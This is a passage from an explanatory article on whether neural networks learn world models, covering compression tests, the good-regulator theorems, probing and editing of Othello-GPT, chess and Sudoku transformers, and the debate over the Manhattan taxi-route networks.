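Vafa and colleagues also ran the test on large language models, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far leave open. They gave a model two different lists of statements that left the same arrangements open, then asked whether a further statement was still possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the seating completely, but its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. The other models, all from 2024 or earlier, also did far better at solving the puzzles than on the new measures. The highest compression score in the paper's table is 0.53, for a version of Qwen, which conflicts with the statement in the text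 that no model exceeded 40%.

Vafa's group concludes that a model can solve such puzzles without a coherent world model. But the compression score is strict, because a model failed a state if its answers differed on any of five further statements. Suppose a model tracked the arrangements properly but misjudged 10% of statements at random. Its two answers to a statement would agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and all five pairs would agree with probability 0.82⁵, or about 0.37. So a low score could come from an incoherent model or from a coherent one that makes frequent slips, and these problems need different remedies.

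### Maps, orreries and simulators

The corridor test requires more than the vacuum cleaner's floor plan, because a network could represent the current room without representing where a step to the left leads. Li and colleagues place their definition at the "map" level of Jacob Andreas's scale. Vafa's criterion covers how states follow one another, which is closer to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system that can be cranked forward.

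Andreas thinks being a model is a matter of degree. A better model can be used to answer more kinds of questions, but it is harder to build and set up. People could make a map in the Stone Age and an orrery in a Renaissance goldsmith's shop, but they needed semiconductors to run a full gravitational simulation. When users can't get an answer directly from a model, one can also ask how much work they have to do to find it. Someone with only a map of the planets could still predict an eclipse with enough extra calculation.

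In 2024 Andreas placed language models between maps and orreries when they produce ordinary text, and somewhat higher when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. He supported this with experiments in which researchers edited a model's activations. They could make the model name Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, as the head of Apple, but the edit didn't change what the model represented about Google. Andreas compares this to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it somewhere else. The rest of the map doesn't adjust, whereas in a simulator the change would also affect whatever depends on it.

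### Must a capable agent have a world model?

If competence required a world model, one could infer the model from behaviour, without probes. The best-known attempt to prove that competence requires one is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system within bounds, such as a thermostat.

Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't establish the claim in their paper's title. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator must respond in the same way whenever the system is in the same state. Conant and Ashby treat the list of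 responses, one for each state, as the model, but the response could be identical in every state, so a heater that is always on would qualify as a model of the room if it kept the room comfortable.

Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement that needs hardly any assumptions. Whenever a device keeps a system within a chosen set of good states, as a heater does when it keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C, an observer can interpret the device's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings that change consistently with what its sensors register. But the beliefs depend partly on the observer's interpretation, and they may be trivial. The heater's only belief could be that the temperature is somewhere in the range, and that belief would never change. Because the theorem holds even when the beliefs are this trivial, it can't help decide whether a language model has an interesting world model.

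Richens and colleagues require much more competence from the agent and reach a stronger conclusion. Their agent receives goals made of steps, for example "reach state 5, then state 2, then take action b". The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities are fixed. The agent can observe the state completely. The world model is the table of transition probabilities, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

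The proof extracts these probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose an action succeeds with unknown probability P, like a biased coin. The experimenter sets a goal with two alternatives: press the left button and then get at most k successes in 100 attempts, or press the right button and then get more than k. A competent agent has to press the button for the likelier alternative. If P is 0.7, it should press right when k is 50 and left when k is 90, and it will switch somewhere around 70. The experimenter can estimate P just from watching the buttons. The error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

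|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 100 and about 0.02 for depth 1,000. Agents that succeed at longer plans must therefore have more accurate models. However, the bound can be large compared with a tiny P, so an agent can be competent without having learned rare events.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Language models predict one token at a time, but this result doesn't carry over to them directly, because they output probabilities and the agent in the theorem outputs only an action.

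No real agent is likely to meet the condition for every goal. To see how much this matters, the researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of them failed completely on some goals. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents achieved deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, which are that the agent's choices are deterministic and that it observes everything. An agent that randomises its choices must still learn its environment, although the model one can extract from it is less accurate. The paper also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

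*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that face changes to the environment itself. An agent that does well across a family of such interventions must have learned an approximate causal model, which contains strictly more information than transition probabilities. If air pressure and a barometer reading always change together, for example, an agent can predict both without representing which one causes the other, until somebody tampers with the barometer. On Andreas's scale, such causal knowledge is closer to the simulator.

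Nobody has shown that a chatbot meets the conditions of these theorems in anything as large as the real world. The theorems also don't show how an agent uses its model. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it.

### Where the criteria disagree

The tests disagree most clearly about a complete lookup table for tic-tac-toe. The table gives the right continuations after every sequence of moves, so it passes Vafa's test. Richens's theorem likewise depends only on an agent's behavior, so a table that achieved all the required goals would count as containing a world model. Li's group examines internals partly to exclude such tables.

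Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. Correct continuations are enough for a passenger who wants correct directions. Someone who wants to predict the effects of damaging or retraining part of the system needs to know whether it stores one representation or a million separate answers. The disagreement matters less in domains too large for a table, such as Othello, because a network that passed the compression and distinction tests there would almost have to track something like the board.

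A network can also have a world model by Li's definition and fail Vafa's test. A probe may read the state accurately, and an intervention may change the output as predicted, while heuristics elsewhere in the network also affect which continuations it accepts. If a heuristic makes the network accept a continuation after one sequence but reject it after another that leads to the same state, the compression score for that pair is 0. Something like this may have happened in a transformer that Vafa's group trained on Manhattan taxi routes.

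Richens and colleagues raise a different objection to the evidence from activations. They argue that researchers risk circular reasoning if they count a system as having a world model only when its behaviour adapts consistently to interventions, because such adaptation already implies a causal model. This objection would apply to researchers who assume the consistency, but not to those who measure it by editing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted, because that test could fail.

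Several of these researchers expect real networks to be mixtures. Andreas thinks that language models probably combine surface patterns with "some amount of deeper structured model building". Li and colleagues' definition allows for this, because a world model whose equations hold only approximately explains only part of the network's behaviour. Quanta Magazine is less generous. It compares a coherent world model to an elephant, and says that researchers who look for one find bits of snake, tree and rope. It grants that a huge number of such fragments can work very well, but sees their main weakness as a lack of robustness when conditions change.

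The corridor program would become a mixture if it also tracked the room number but used it for only half of its decisions. A probe would find the room number, and changing it would sometimes change which moves the program accepted, but the program's compression score would still be poor.

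## Models trained from scratch on board games

Researchers can most easily study a mixture of world model and heuristics in a network they trained themselves. Since 2022, several groups have trained small transformers only on records of games or puzzles. Such a network has no system prompt, contractors' ratings or tools, so its abilities can only have come from the training data and the architecture. A game also gives researchers a definite state to look for. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) sets out formally, the moves so far and the fixed rules of Othello determine exactly one position. The network is given the moves but not the rules or the board.

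### What the Othello network receives

Othello-GPT, the network in *Emergent World Representations*, receives a game as a sequence of tokens, one per move. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four central ones, which are full from the start. The tokens are arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4. The network has eight layers and about 25 million parameters.

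In Othello, a new disc must enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The enclosed discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions at once, as Beckmann and Queloz point out, so a list of moves does not directly give the colour of any square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained one copy of the network on 20 million games in which a program played random legal moves, and another on human championship games from a collection of about 140,000. Someone wrote Othello's rules into the program that generated the random games, but not into the network, which could learn them only from patterns in the moves.

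On new games, the first network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, the second's 5.17%, and an untrained copy's 93.29%. The researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, from the training data to check that the network had not memorised whole games. A network trained on the rest had an error rate of 0.02% on games it could not have seen. It could still have memorised local patterns, because the same arrangements of a few discs turn up after every opening.

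### Decoding the board and editing it

The researchers tried to read each square as black, white or empty with linear probes, which compute weighted sums, and with nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks with one hidden layer. The table gives each kind's lowest error rate across the model's layers.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
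| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Training hardly improved the linear probes' accuracy, and Li's group concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

To find out whether the network uses this information, they took a partial game, chose one disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified the disc as the other colour. They then compared the N legal moves in the altered position with the network's N most probable moves, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Over 1,000 cases the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, they used positions that no legal game can reach and that therefore could not have appeared in training, and the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

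### Could the probe have computed the board?

Melanie Mitchell was at first unimpressed by these results. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she objects that a nonlinear probe trained on the correct boards might be powerful enough to compute the position on its own from activations that held only a compressed list of the moves.

The comparison with the untrained network partly answers her objection. That network's activations also contain information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong. But training might have put the moves in a form from which a probe could compute the board more easily.

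The better answer came from Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that linear probes had failed because researchers had asked them for the wrong thing. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Let s be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The network represents

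m = s · t,

which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply m by t, and a weighted sum can't multiply two activations together. A nonlinear probe can do the equivalent.

When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes got up to 99.6% of them right. With the old labels, linear probes reached about 75%. The new probes also made editing much simpler. Li's group had needed repeated steps of gradient descent to change a disc, whereas Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the activations in each layer:

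x′ = x + αd,

where d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" and α sets the strength. After they flipped a disc this way, the network's predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc, the average was 0.02.

A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, which can't replay a game of Othello from a list of moves, so Mitchell's objection has little force against linear probes. She writes that she changed her mind, and that she and some collaborators tried to disprove the new result and failed. A separate doubt was whether the network uses the information, and the edits show that it does.

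One control in the 2023 paper is less convincing because the linear probe on an untrained network probably did not train properly. It was right about 35% of the time, whereas always guessing the most common state of each square would be right 62% of the time. Li's linear control, which was right about 73% of the time, is a fairer baseline, although it used the old labels.

Later work repeated the finding in other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and matched their representations to the right places on the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled pairs. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe worked even on a one-layer network. Such a network has too few layers to follow a game move by move, so it must estimate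 the board in some quicker way.

### One narrow rule in an actual position

In 2024, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun and two colleagues asked how the full-sized network computes the board. Their report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, describes many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One of them depends on a neuron in the second layer:

*If A4 was the last move, and B4 and C4 are occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".*

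The rule applies in this short legal game, in which Black moves first: C5, C4, B3, B4, D3, C6, A4. The last move affects one line of the board.

| | A4 | B4 | C4 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Black plays A4 | Empty | White | White | Black |
| After Black plays A4 | Black | Black | Black | Black |
| Effect of the rule | None | Towards "theirs" | Towards "theirs" | Towards "theirs" |

The two white discs are between Black's new disc and the black disc at D4, so both flip to black. White moves next, so the new disc and the two flipped discs belong to the opponent, and the rule is correct for all three squares.

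The network applies the rule in steps. Attention heads in the first layer pass on the information that B4 appeared earlier in the list. This turns off a neuron that would otherwise suppress the rule's neuron. The rule's neuron then fires and changes the representation of the three squares.

The rule ignores colour, so it can be wrong. Suppose B4, C4 and D4 were all white and Black's move to A4 was legal only because it flipped discs along another line. None of the three discs would flip, but the neuron would still push them towards "theirs". The report found that in such cases the network takes longer to reach the correct colours, and later layers correct the mistake. The neuron also doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

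Lin and colleagues found similar neurons for legal moves. Othello has 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. In three of the later layers, individual neurons detected about 75% of these arrangements almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had progressed, which is useful because corners are never legal in the first few moves. They thought the whole algorithm was probably a collection of independent heuristics, but they could not exclude a more compact algorithm working alongside the heuristics.

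In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules. They fitted a short decision tree to each neuron, a chain of at most four questions such as "Is E2 mine?", and tested how well it predicted the neuron's activity. In one late layer, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well.

Singh and colleagues also switched neurons off. In one position the move H3 was legal along a diagonal, and when they disabled the neurons for that diagonal, the probability of H3 fell to between those of the legal and illegal moves. Across 48 squares outside the centre, disabling the neurons for one pattern cut the move's probability to under a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases when that pattern made the move legal, and in 8% of cases when a different pattern did. So the neurons do roughly what the trees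 describe, but in most cases the network could still partly recognise the move without them. The researchers infer that they have missed other mechanisms.

### Can many rules make up one model?

Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses the representation, but she doubts that it is compact. She requires a world model to be abstract and easy to use, and she compares the network's collection of rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers used to predict the positions of the planets. Her test is whether the representation adapts to something new. Somebody who understands Othello could play on a 10×10 board, but rules about specific squares such as A4 and B4 wouldn't help with the new squares.

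Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a world model. Othello-GPT has one by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, which doesn't limit how many rules a network may use to compute its representation of the state.

Commenters on the 2024 report made a more substantial reply, arguing that any algorithm looks fragmented when it runs mostly in parallel, as Othello-GPT's must. The simplest method is to update the board after each move, but a game lasts up to 60 moves and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. When it computes the board after move 40, it can't use the finished board from move 39, which becomes available only in a layer too late to help. Similarly, a program that checks every square in a loop is a few lines long, but if 60 processors each check one square, the same program looks like 60 unrelated tests.

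One commenter suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. The 1,036 arrangements for legal moves follow from one sentence about enclosing a line. The rule for A4 is harder to derive from Othello's rules, because it ignores colour and is sometimes wrong. Even if a short description exists, a person could use it to design neurons for a larger board but the trained network could not, so Mitchell's point about new situations still holds.

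Late in the game, the network also seems to use both a shortcut and its internal representation of the board. From about move 30 onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most squares are full by then, and an empty one is increasingly likely to be legal, so a shortcut can predict legal moves well. But editing the internal board still changed the predicted moves in these positions, with 0.11 errors on average compared with 1.99 without the edit.

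In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves. This probability rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. That is compatible with the much lower error rate in the original paper, which counted only the network's top choice.

The choice of training games makes a larger difference. Cao's group reports that Vafa and colleagues found that the network trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have this problem. Random play reaches positions that experts avoid, and a network trained only on expert games can rely on patterns that fail in those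 positions. The two training sets also differed in size by a factor of more than 100, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

### A network trained on chess

Chess adds different kinds of pieces and more complicated moves. In 2021 Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on records of chess games and concluded from its moves that it was tracking the board, but they didn't look inside the model for a representation of the board.

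In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Adam Karvonen, who also worked on both studies of Othello rules, trained a transformer to predict the next character in records of real chess games. Using linear probes, he found a representation of the board position inside the network, and he could change the network's moves by editing it. He also found an estimate of the players' skill, which helps with prediction because weak players choose different moves from strong ones. Carlini had suspected something similar in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because it played worse after a series of absurd moves.

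Karvonen's result shows that a network can form a board representation from human games alone, despite the poor results with championship Othello. It doesn't settle how the network computes the board, and Mitchell thinks collections of heuristics may explain the chess results too.

### Rows, columns and boxes in Sudoku

A Sudoku player fills a 9×9 grid so that each row, column and 3×3 box contains every digit from 1 to 9. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. Each token represents a cell and a digit, such as "row 3, column 5 is 9". The transformer solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

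As in the Othello studies, the first probes were for the contents of each cell. These linear probes identified the digit in a Sudoku cell correctly at most about 80% of the time. But probes for whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. There were 243 of these probes, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes.

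This arrangement suits the puzzle, because deciding whether a 9 can go in an empty cell requires knowing whether the cell's row, column or box already has a 9, not where it is. The information needed for the next placement is easy to read from the network, while exact cell contents are harder to recover. Researchers who probed only for cell contents, the obvious choice, would have underestimated how much the network had learned about the puzzle.

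Suppose the row of an empty cell contains 1, 2 and 4, its column 5, 6 and 7, and its box 3 and 8. Only 9 remains, and Sudoku players call this a naked single. The network handles it in two stages:

1. Attention heads in the middle layers each concentrate on particular rows, columns or boxes. They lower the scores of digits already present there and raise those of missing digits. Before the network's final block of neurons, the correct digit already has the highest score for the cell in 98.8% of cases.
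2. In that final block, a neuron for the cell fires when exactly one digit is possible. It raises the scores of all nine digits for that cell by about the same amount. The correct digit was already ahead of the other eight, so it now beats the candidates for other cells as well.

The researchers found 91 such neurons, one for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten. On boards with two naked singles, disabling the neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill lowered the probability of that placement by 0.59, and the network tended to fill the other cell instead. When the researchers edited the row, column and box directions so that the next digit appeared to be already present, the network's top prediction changed in about 99% of cases.

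Listed one by one, these 91 neurons look like 91 narrow rules, each useless for any other cell, but one sentence describes them all. In the dispute about Othello, a list of local rules inside a network is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an orderly method. The Sudoku network would presumably still fail on a 16×16 grid, since it has no tokens or neurons for the extra cells.

The training solutions came from a solver that people had written, and its code always fills in every naked single before trying anything else. An engineer therefore wrote the rule into the program that produced the examples, and training by gradient descent then produced neurons that imitate it. The network learned the rule, in that nobody put it into the network's code or parameters, but it did not discover the strategy unaided. Kniazev and Fijalkow have not tested whether the same neurons appear in networks of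 other sizes or in networks trained on other kinds of solution.

### From games to ordinary text

These networks show that predicting the next token can be enough for a model to learn to represent a state that the training data never shows. They are much weaker evidence about what a general language model learns from text.

A list of Othello moves records the whole game, whereas a news story about a flood omits almost everything about the river. Every game in the training data also follows the rules, while text contains mistakes, lies and fiction. The 20 million random games cover the possibilities of Othello far more evenly than people's writing covers the world. People write for a purpose, just as championship players choose moves to win, so in that respect text may be more like the championship games, which produced the less reliable Othello network.

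A network's size also affects what it learns. Lin and colleagues think Othello-GPT is much too large for its task, which lets it memorise many separate rules. A smaller network might have to find something more compact. A language model has far more parameters, which could let it memorise even more, but it also has far more to learn, so it may have less room for each subject.

Researchers know exactly what an Othello board contains and can automatically label millions of positions to train a probe. Even so, they first tried the wrong labels; the right ones were "mine" and "yours". For a conversation about a divorce or a failing business, nobody has a complete list of what the state includes, let alone knows how a network might represent it.

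## The Manhattan taxi model and its two opposite readings

A city's streets are nearly as well defined as an Othello board. Researchers can list every intersection and legal turn, so they can compare a network's routes and activations with the real map. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, tested the routes they produced, and concluded that the networks had not learned the map. In September 2026 another group found an accurate map in the activations of the best of these networks.

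### Three kinds of route

Vafa's group used a digital street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training example contained an origin, a destination, a series of compass directions such as "N NW NE E", and a marker for the end of the ride. The examples didn't name the intersections along the way, so a network had to infer the taxi's location. The group built three datasets and trained a separate network on each.

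- Shortest paths: a program computed the shortest route between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides from 2014.
- Noisy shortest paths: the program did the same after randomly lengthening the streets, as traffic might.
- Random walks: the program started at a random intersection and made random legal moves. No taxi ride was involved.

The networks did well on new pairs of origins and destinations from the same datasets. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest. The networks did much worse on the other tests.

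| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Top choice for the next move is legal | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes when detours replace 75% of moves | 0% | 0% | 51% |

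The compression score, which compares the continuations a network accepts after two routes to the same place, depends heavily on the threshold for acceptance. With a threshold of 10% instead of the usual 1%, the random-walk network scored 0.16. With a threshold of one in a million, it scored 0.99 but could hardly distinguish between different places.

For the detours in the table, the researchers replaced the network's move with the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability. When they replaced 1% of the shortest-path network's moves, 66% of its routes were valid, and when they replaced 10%, only 6% were.

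### A map with flyovers

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They had the network produce routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, and a program pieced them together into a map. The program used real streets wherever it could. When a route made an impossible move, the program added a nonexistent street, choosing the one that allowed the rest of the route to continue for as long as possible.

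The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. Vafa's group concluded that its transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". They thought this mattered because, as the detour failures showed, a network may give good directions until a driver has to leave the usual route.

Occasional wrong turns by a network that otherwise had the right map can't explain the flyovers. To test this explanation, the researchers took correct routes and changed one direction in some of them, matching the network's error rate. The program drew a much better map from these routes than from the network's.

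This control doesn't rule out a network that has the right map but tracks its position incorrectly. After a single altered direction, the rest of the route still follows real streets from the true next corner, so one short invented street will usually make the route fit the map. If the network has the wrong position, its later moves may match a different part of the city, and the program has to invent stranger streets to fit them.

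### The map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked for the map in the activations of the random-walk network, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For each intersection v they averaged the activations over many visits, then subtracted the average for all intersections:

u(v) = c(v) − c̄.

This average, the vector u(v), serves as the network's feature for that intersection. The taxi's location as represented in the network can then be read off by finding the intersection whose average is closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method identified the correct intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

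They then tested whether the network uses this information. Suppose the goal is one block east of intersection X and one block south of intersection T. A taxi at X should go east, and a taxi at T should go south. The researchers subtracted the feature for X from the activations and added the feature for T. If the network uses these features, its prediction should change from east to south. In 200 such cases, the network predicted the new direction 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used features of random intersections and 0% without an edit.

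The network also represents the streets. When the researchers passed an intersection's average activations directly to the network's output step, they recovered the complete set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. The set of legal moves doesn't show where each move leads, so they also trained a probe for each of the eight directions to predict the next intersection. At intersections left out of the probes' training, the probes picked the right one of about 4,500 candidates 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% with shuffled answers.

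The network tracks its position using its record of recent positions instead of recomputing everything from the list of turns. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the past positions from the activations reduced the accuracy of the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%. When only the last six were kept, accuracy was 91.7%.

Finally, the network has something like a compass that points to the goal. The angle in two dimensions of its activations corresponds to the direction of the destination, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When Beckmann and colleagues set the angle, the taxi headed roughly in that direction. When they removed the compass, over 99% of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached distant destinations on only 23% of rides, down from 94%. The network therefore needs the compass to pick useful moves from the legal ones it identifies using the streets.

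### How overlapping features produce illegal moves

In Vafa's map-drawing test, the random-walk network still makes an illegal move on 8.5% of rides. Beckmann's group traces most of these errors to superposition, in which a network stores features in overlapping directions. The network's 4,516 intersection features lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is only 48 degrees.

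Because of the overlap, activating one feature partly activates others. Let w be the strength of the signal for the true intersection, c the overlap between its feature and that of some wrong intersection (the cosine of the angle between them), and n the noise that happens to point towards the wrong one. The wrong intersection then has a score of about wc + n. It beats the true intersection's score of w when

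n > w(1 − c).

With a signal of 450, a wrong intersection with an overlap of 0.65 needs noise above 158 to win, and one with an overlap of 0.08 needs 414. If the signal drops to 171, the typical strength in the worst group of failures, 60 and 157 are enough. An illegal move can then come about as follows:

1. Late in a long ride, with the goal still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens.
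2. Noise makes the feature for a wrong intersection the most active one.
3. That feature raises the scores of the moves that are legal at the wrong intersection.
4. The network picks one of these moves, and the taxi's real location has no street in that direction.

In training, the taxi was very rarely still far from its goal after a long ride. Beckmann and colleagues looked at moments when it had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 to go. These moments make up 0.1% of positions in rides like those used for training and 5.4% of positions in the map-drawing test, but they account for 57% of the illegal moves in that test.

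The reverse experiment supports this account. The researchers pushed healthy activations towards a wrong intersection. At the strongest setting, the network's top choice became an illegal move in 48% of cases, and every one of these moves was legal at the wrong intersection. Random pushes of the same size produced illegal moves in at most 12% of cases.

Not every failure follows the four steps exactly. In 25% of the illegal moves, the most active intersection was wrong but fairly similar to the true one. In 29%, the signal was so weak that an unrelated intersection was the most active. In another 24%, the true intersection was still the most active, but several wrong ones together promoted an illegal move. In 16%, a feature that triggers stopping was also active late in the ride, and the activations were unusually noisy. In most of the rest, random sampling happened to pick a move to which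 the network had given almost no probability. Clearing the noise from the position signal cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

### Why many position errors do no harm

The features for intersections with the same set of legal moves tend to point in similar directions, an arrangement that Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by legal moves and found that 91% of the features were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's.

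Suppose a taxi is at a corner where it can go only north or east. The features most likely to be confused with that corner's feature belong to other corners with the same two options. If the network mistakes one of these corners for another, its next move will still be legal, and its record of recent positions gives it a chance to correct the mistake. In the large random-walk network, about two thirds of position errors disappeared within five moves.

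In a later study that includes experiments on planetary orbits, Vafa's group also noticed that networks tend to group states with the same permitted next moves, and criticized this tendency. In the random-walk network, the intersections within each group are still distinguishable, so grouping mainly reduces the harm done when the network confuses two of them. It would be a serious fault if the network could tell only the groups apart.

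### Giving the network its correct position

If the network has a good map but tracks the taxi's position on it incorrectly, supplying the correct position should help. To test this, Beckmann's group added the feature for the taxi's true intersection at layer 11 after every move.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with 75% adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
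| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

(Vafa's group had measured 51% on the detour test, with a standard error of five points.)

The correction removed about two thirds of the rides with illegal moves, which strongly supports the diagnosis. It removed only about a quarter of the detour failures. Repeated detours push the taxi far from its goal on an improbable route, and in some rides the network stops in the wrong place, so a weak position signal does not fully explain these failures. The researchers also took the true position from the real street map, so the result shows that later layers can use a correct position, but not that the network can reliably supply one.

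This analysis also changes how to interpret the compression score. In all 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct shared position at the end of both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, in the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. A pair fails if a single move in any of 30 continuations falls below the threshold, so longer continuations give it more chances to fail. But the rate of illegal moves also rose, from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand, so length alone doesn't account for the drop.

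### The shortest-path networks

The two networks trained on shortest paths don't contain a comparable map. Beckmann's group ran the same measurements on all three original networks.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where editing the position usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
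| Next intersection identified by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Complete set of legal moves recovered | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The shortest-path network does only modestly better than always guessing the most common set of legal moves, which would be right for 9.6% of intersections. But it does have a usable sense of direction. A network could produce many good short routes by heading towards the goal and reusing familiar sequences of turns, without having information about the streets that short routes avoid. That would also explain why the shortest-path network fails so quickly after a detour, though nobody has shown that it works this way.

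The figure of 12.7% understates how well the shortest-path network represents the taxi's position. It is the share of intersections that pass a strict standard when position is read from average activations. Across all positions, that method was right 53.9% of the time in a separate test, and a trained probe was right 92.3% of the time, close to the 91% that Vafa and colleagues had reported. So the network clearly contains information about the taxi's position.

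However, the network seems to make limited use of the position. When the researchers edited the position along the directions found by the trained probe, the next move changed as predicted in 20.5% of cases, compared with 2.5% without any edit. When they used the averages instead, which were worse for reading the position, it changed as predicted in 35.5%. The probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well the network navigates.

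Information about location is also less orderly in the shortest-path and noisy networks. When the researchers trained probes on three quarters of the intersections and tested them on the rest, the probes identified the current intersection over 99% of the time in the random-walk networks, but only 50.3% of the time in the shortest-path network and 33.2% in the noisy one. This makes the low scores for streets harder to interpret, because the next intersection is hard to identify when the current one can't be identified.

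Vafa's conclusion largely holds for these two networks. Their activations partly record the taxi's location and contain some information about direction, but they don't accurately represent the streets or the legal moves, and the networks fail when a route is unusual. The two studies disagree mainly about the random-walk network.

### What the engineers' choices changed

Engineers gave the map to the program that generated the routes, not to any of these networks. Their choice of routes had the largest measured effect on what the networks learned.

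The shortest-path and random-walk networks are hard to compare directly, because the random-walk network is about 17 times larger and had far more routes to learn from. The noisy shortest-path network is a better comparison. It has the same architecture and size as the random-walk network and processed more tokens in training (about 8.4 billion, compared with 4.7 billion), but it still learned a poor map. The variety of the routes therefore seems to matter more than their quantity. Random walks include streets that a sensible driver would avoid, and they reach the same corner in many ways, so memorised sequences are less useful for predicting which moves are legal. The Othello networks trained on random and championship games showed a similar difference.

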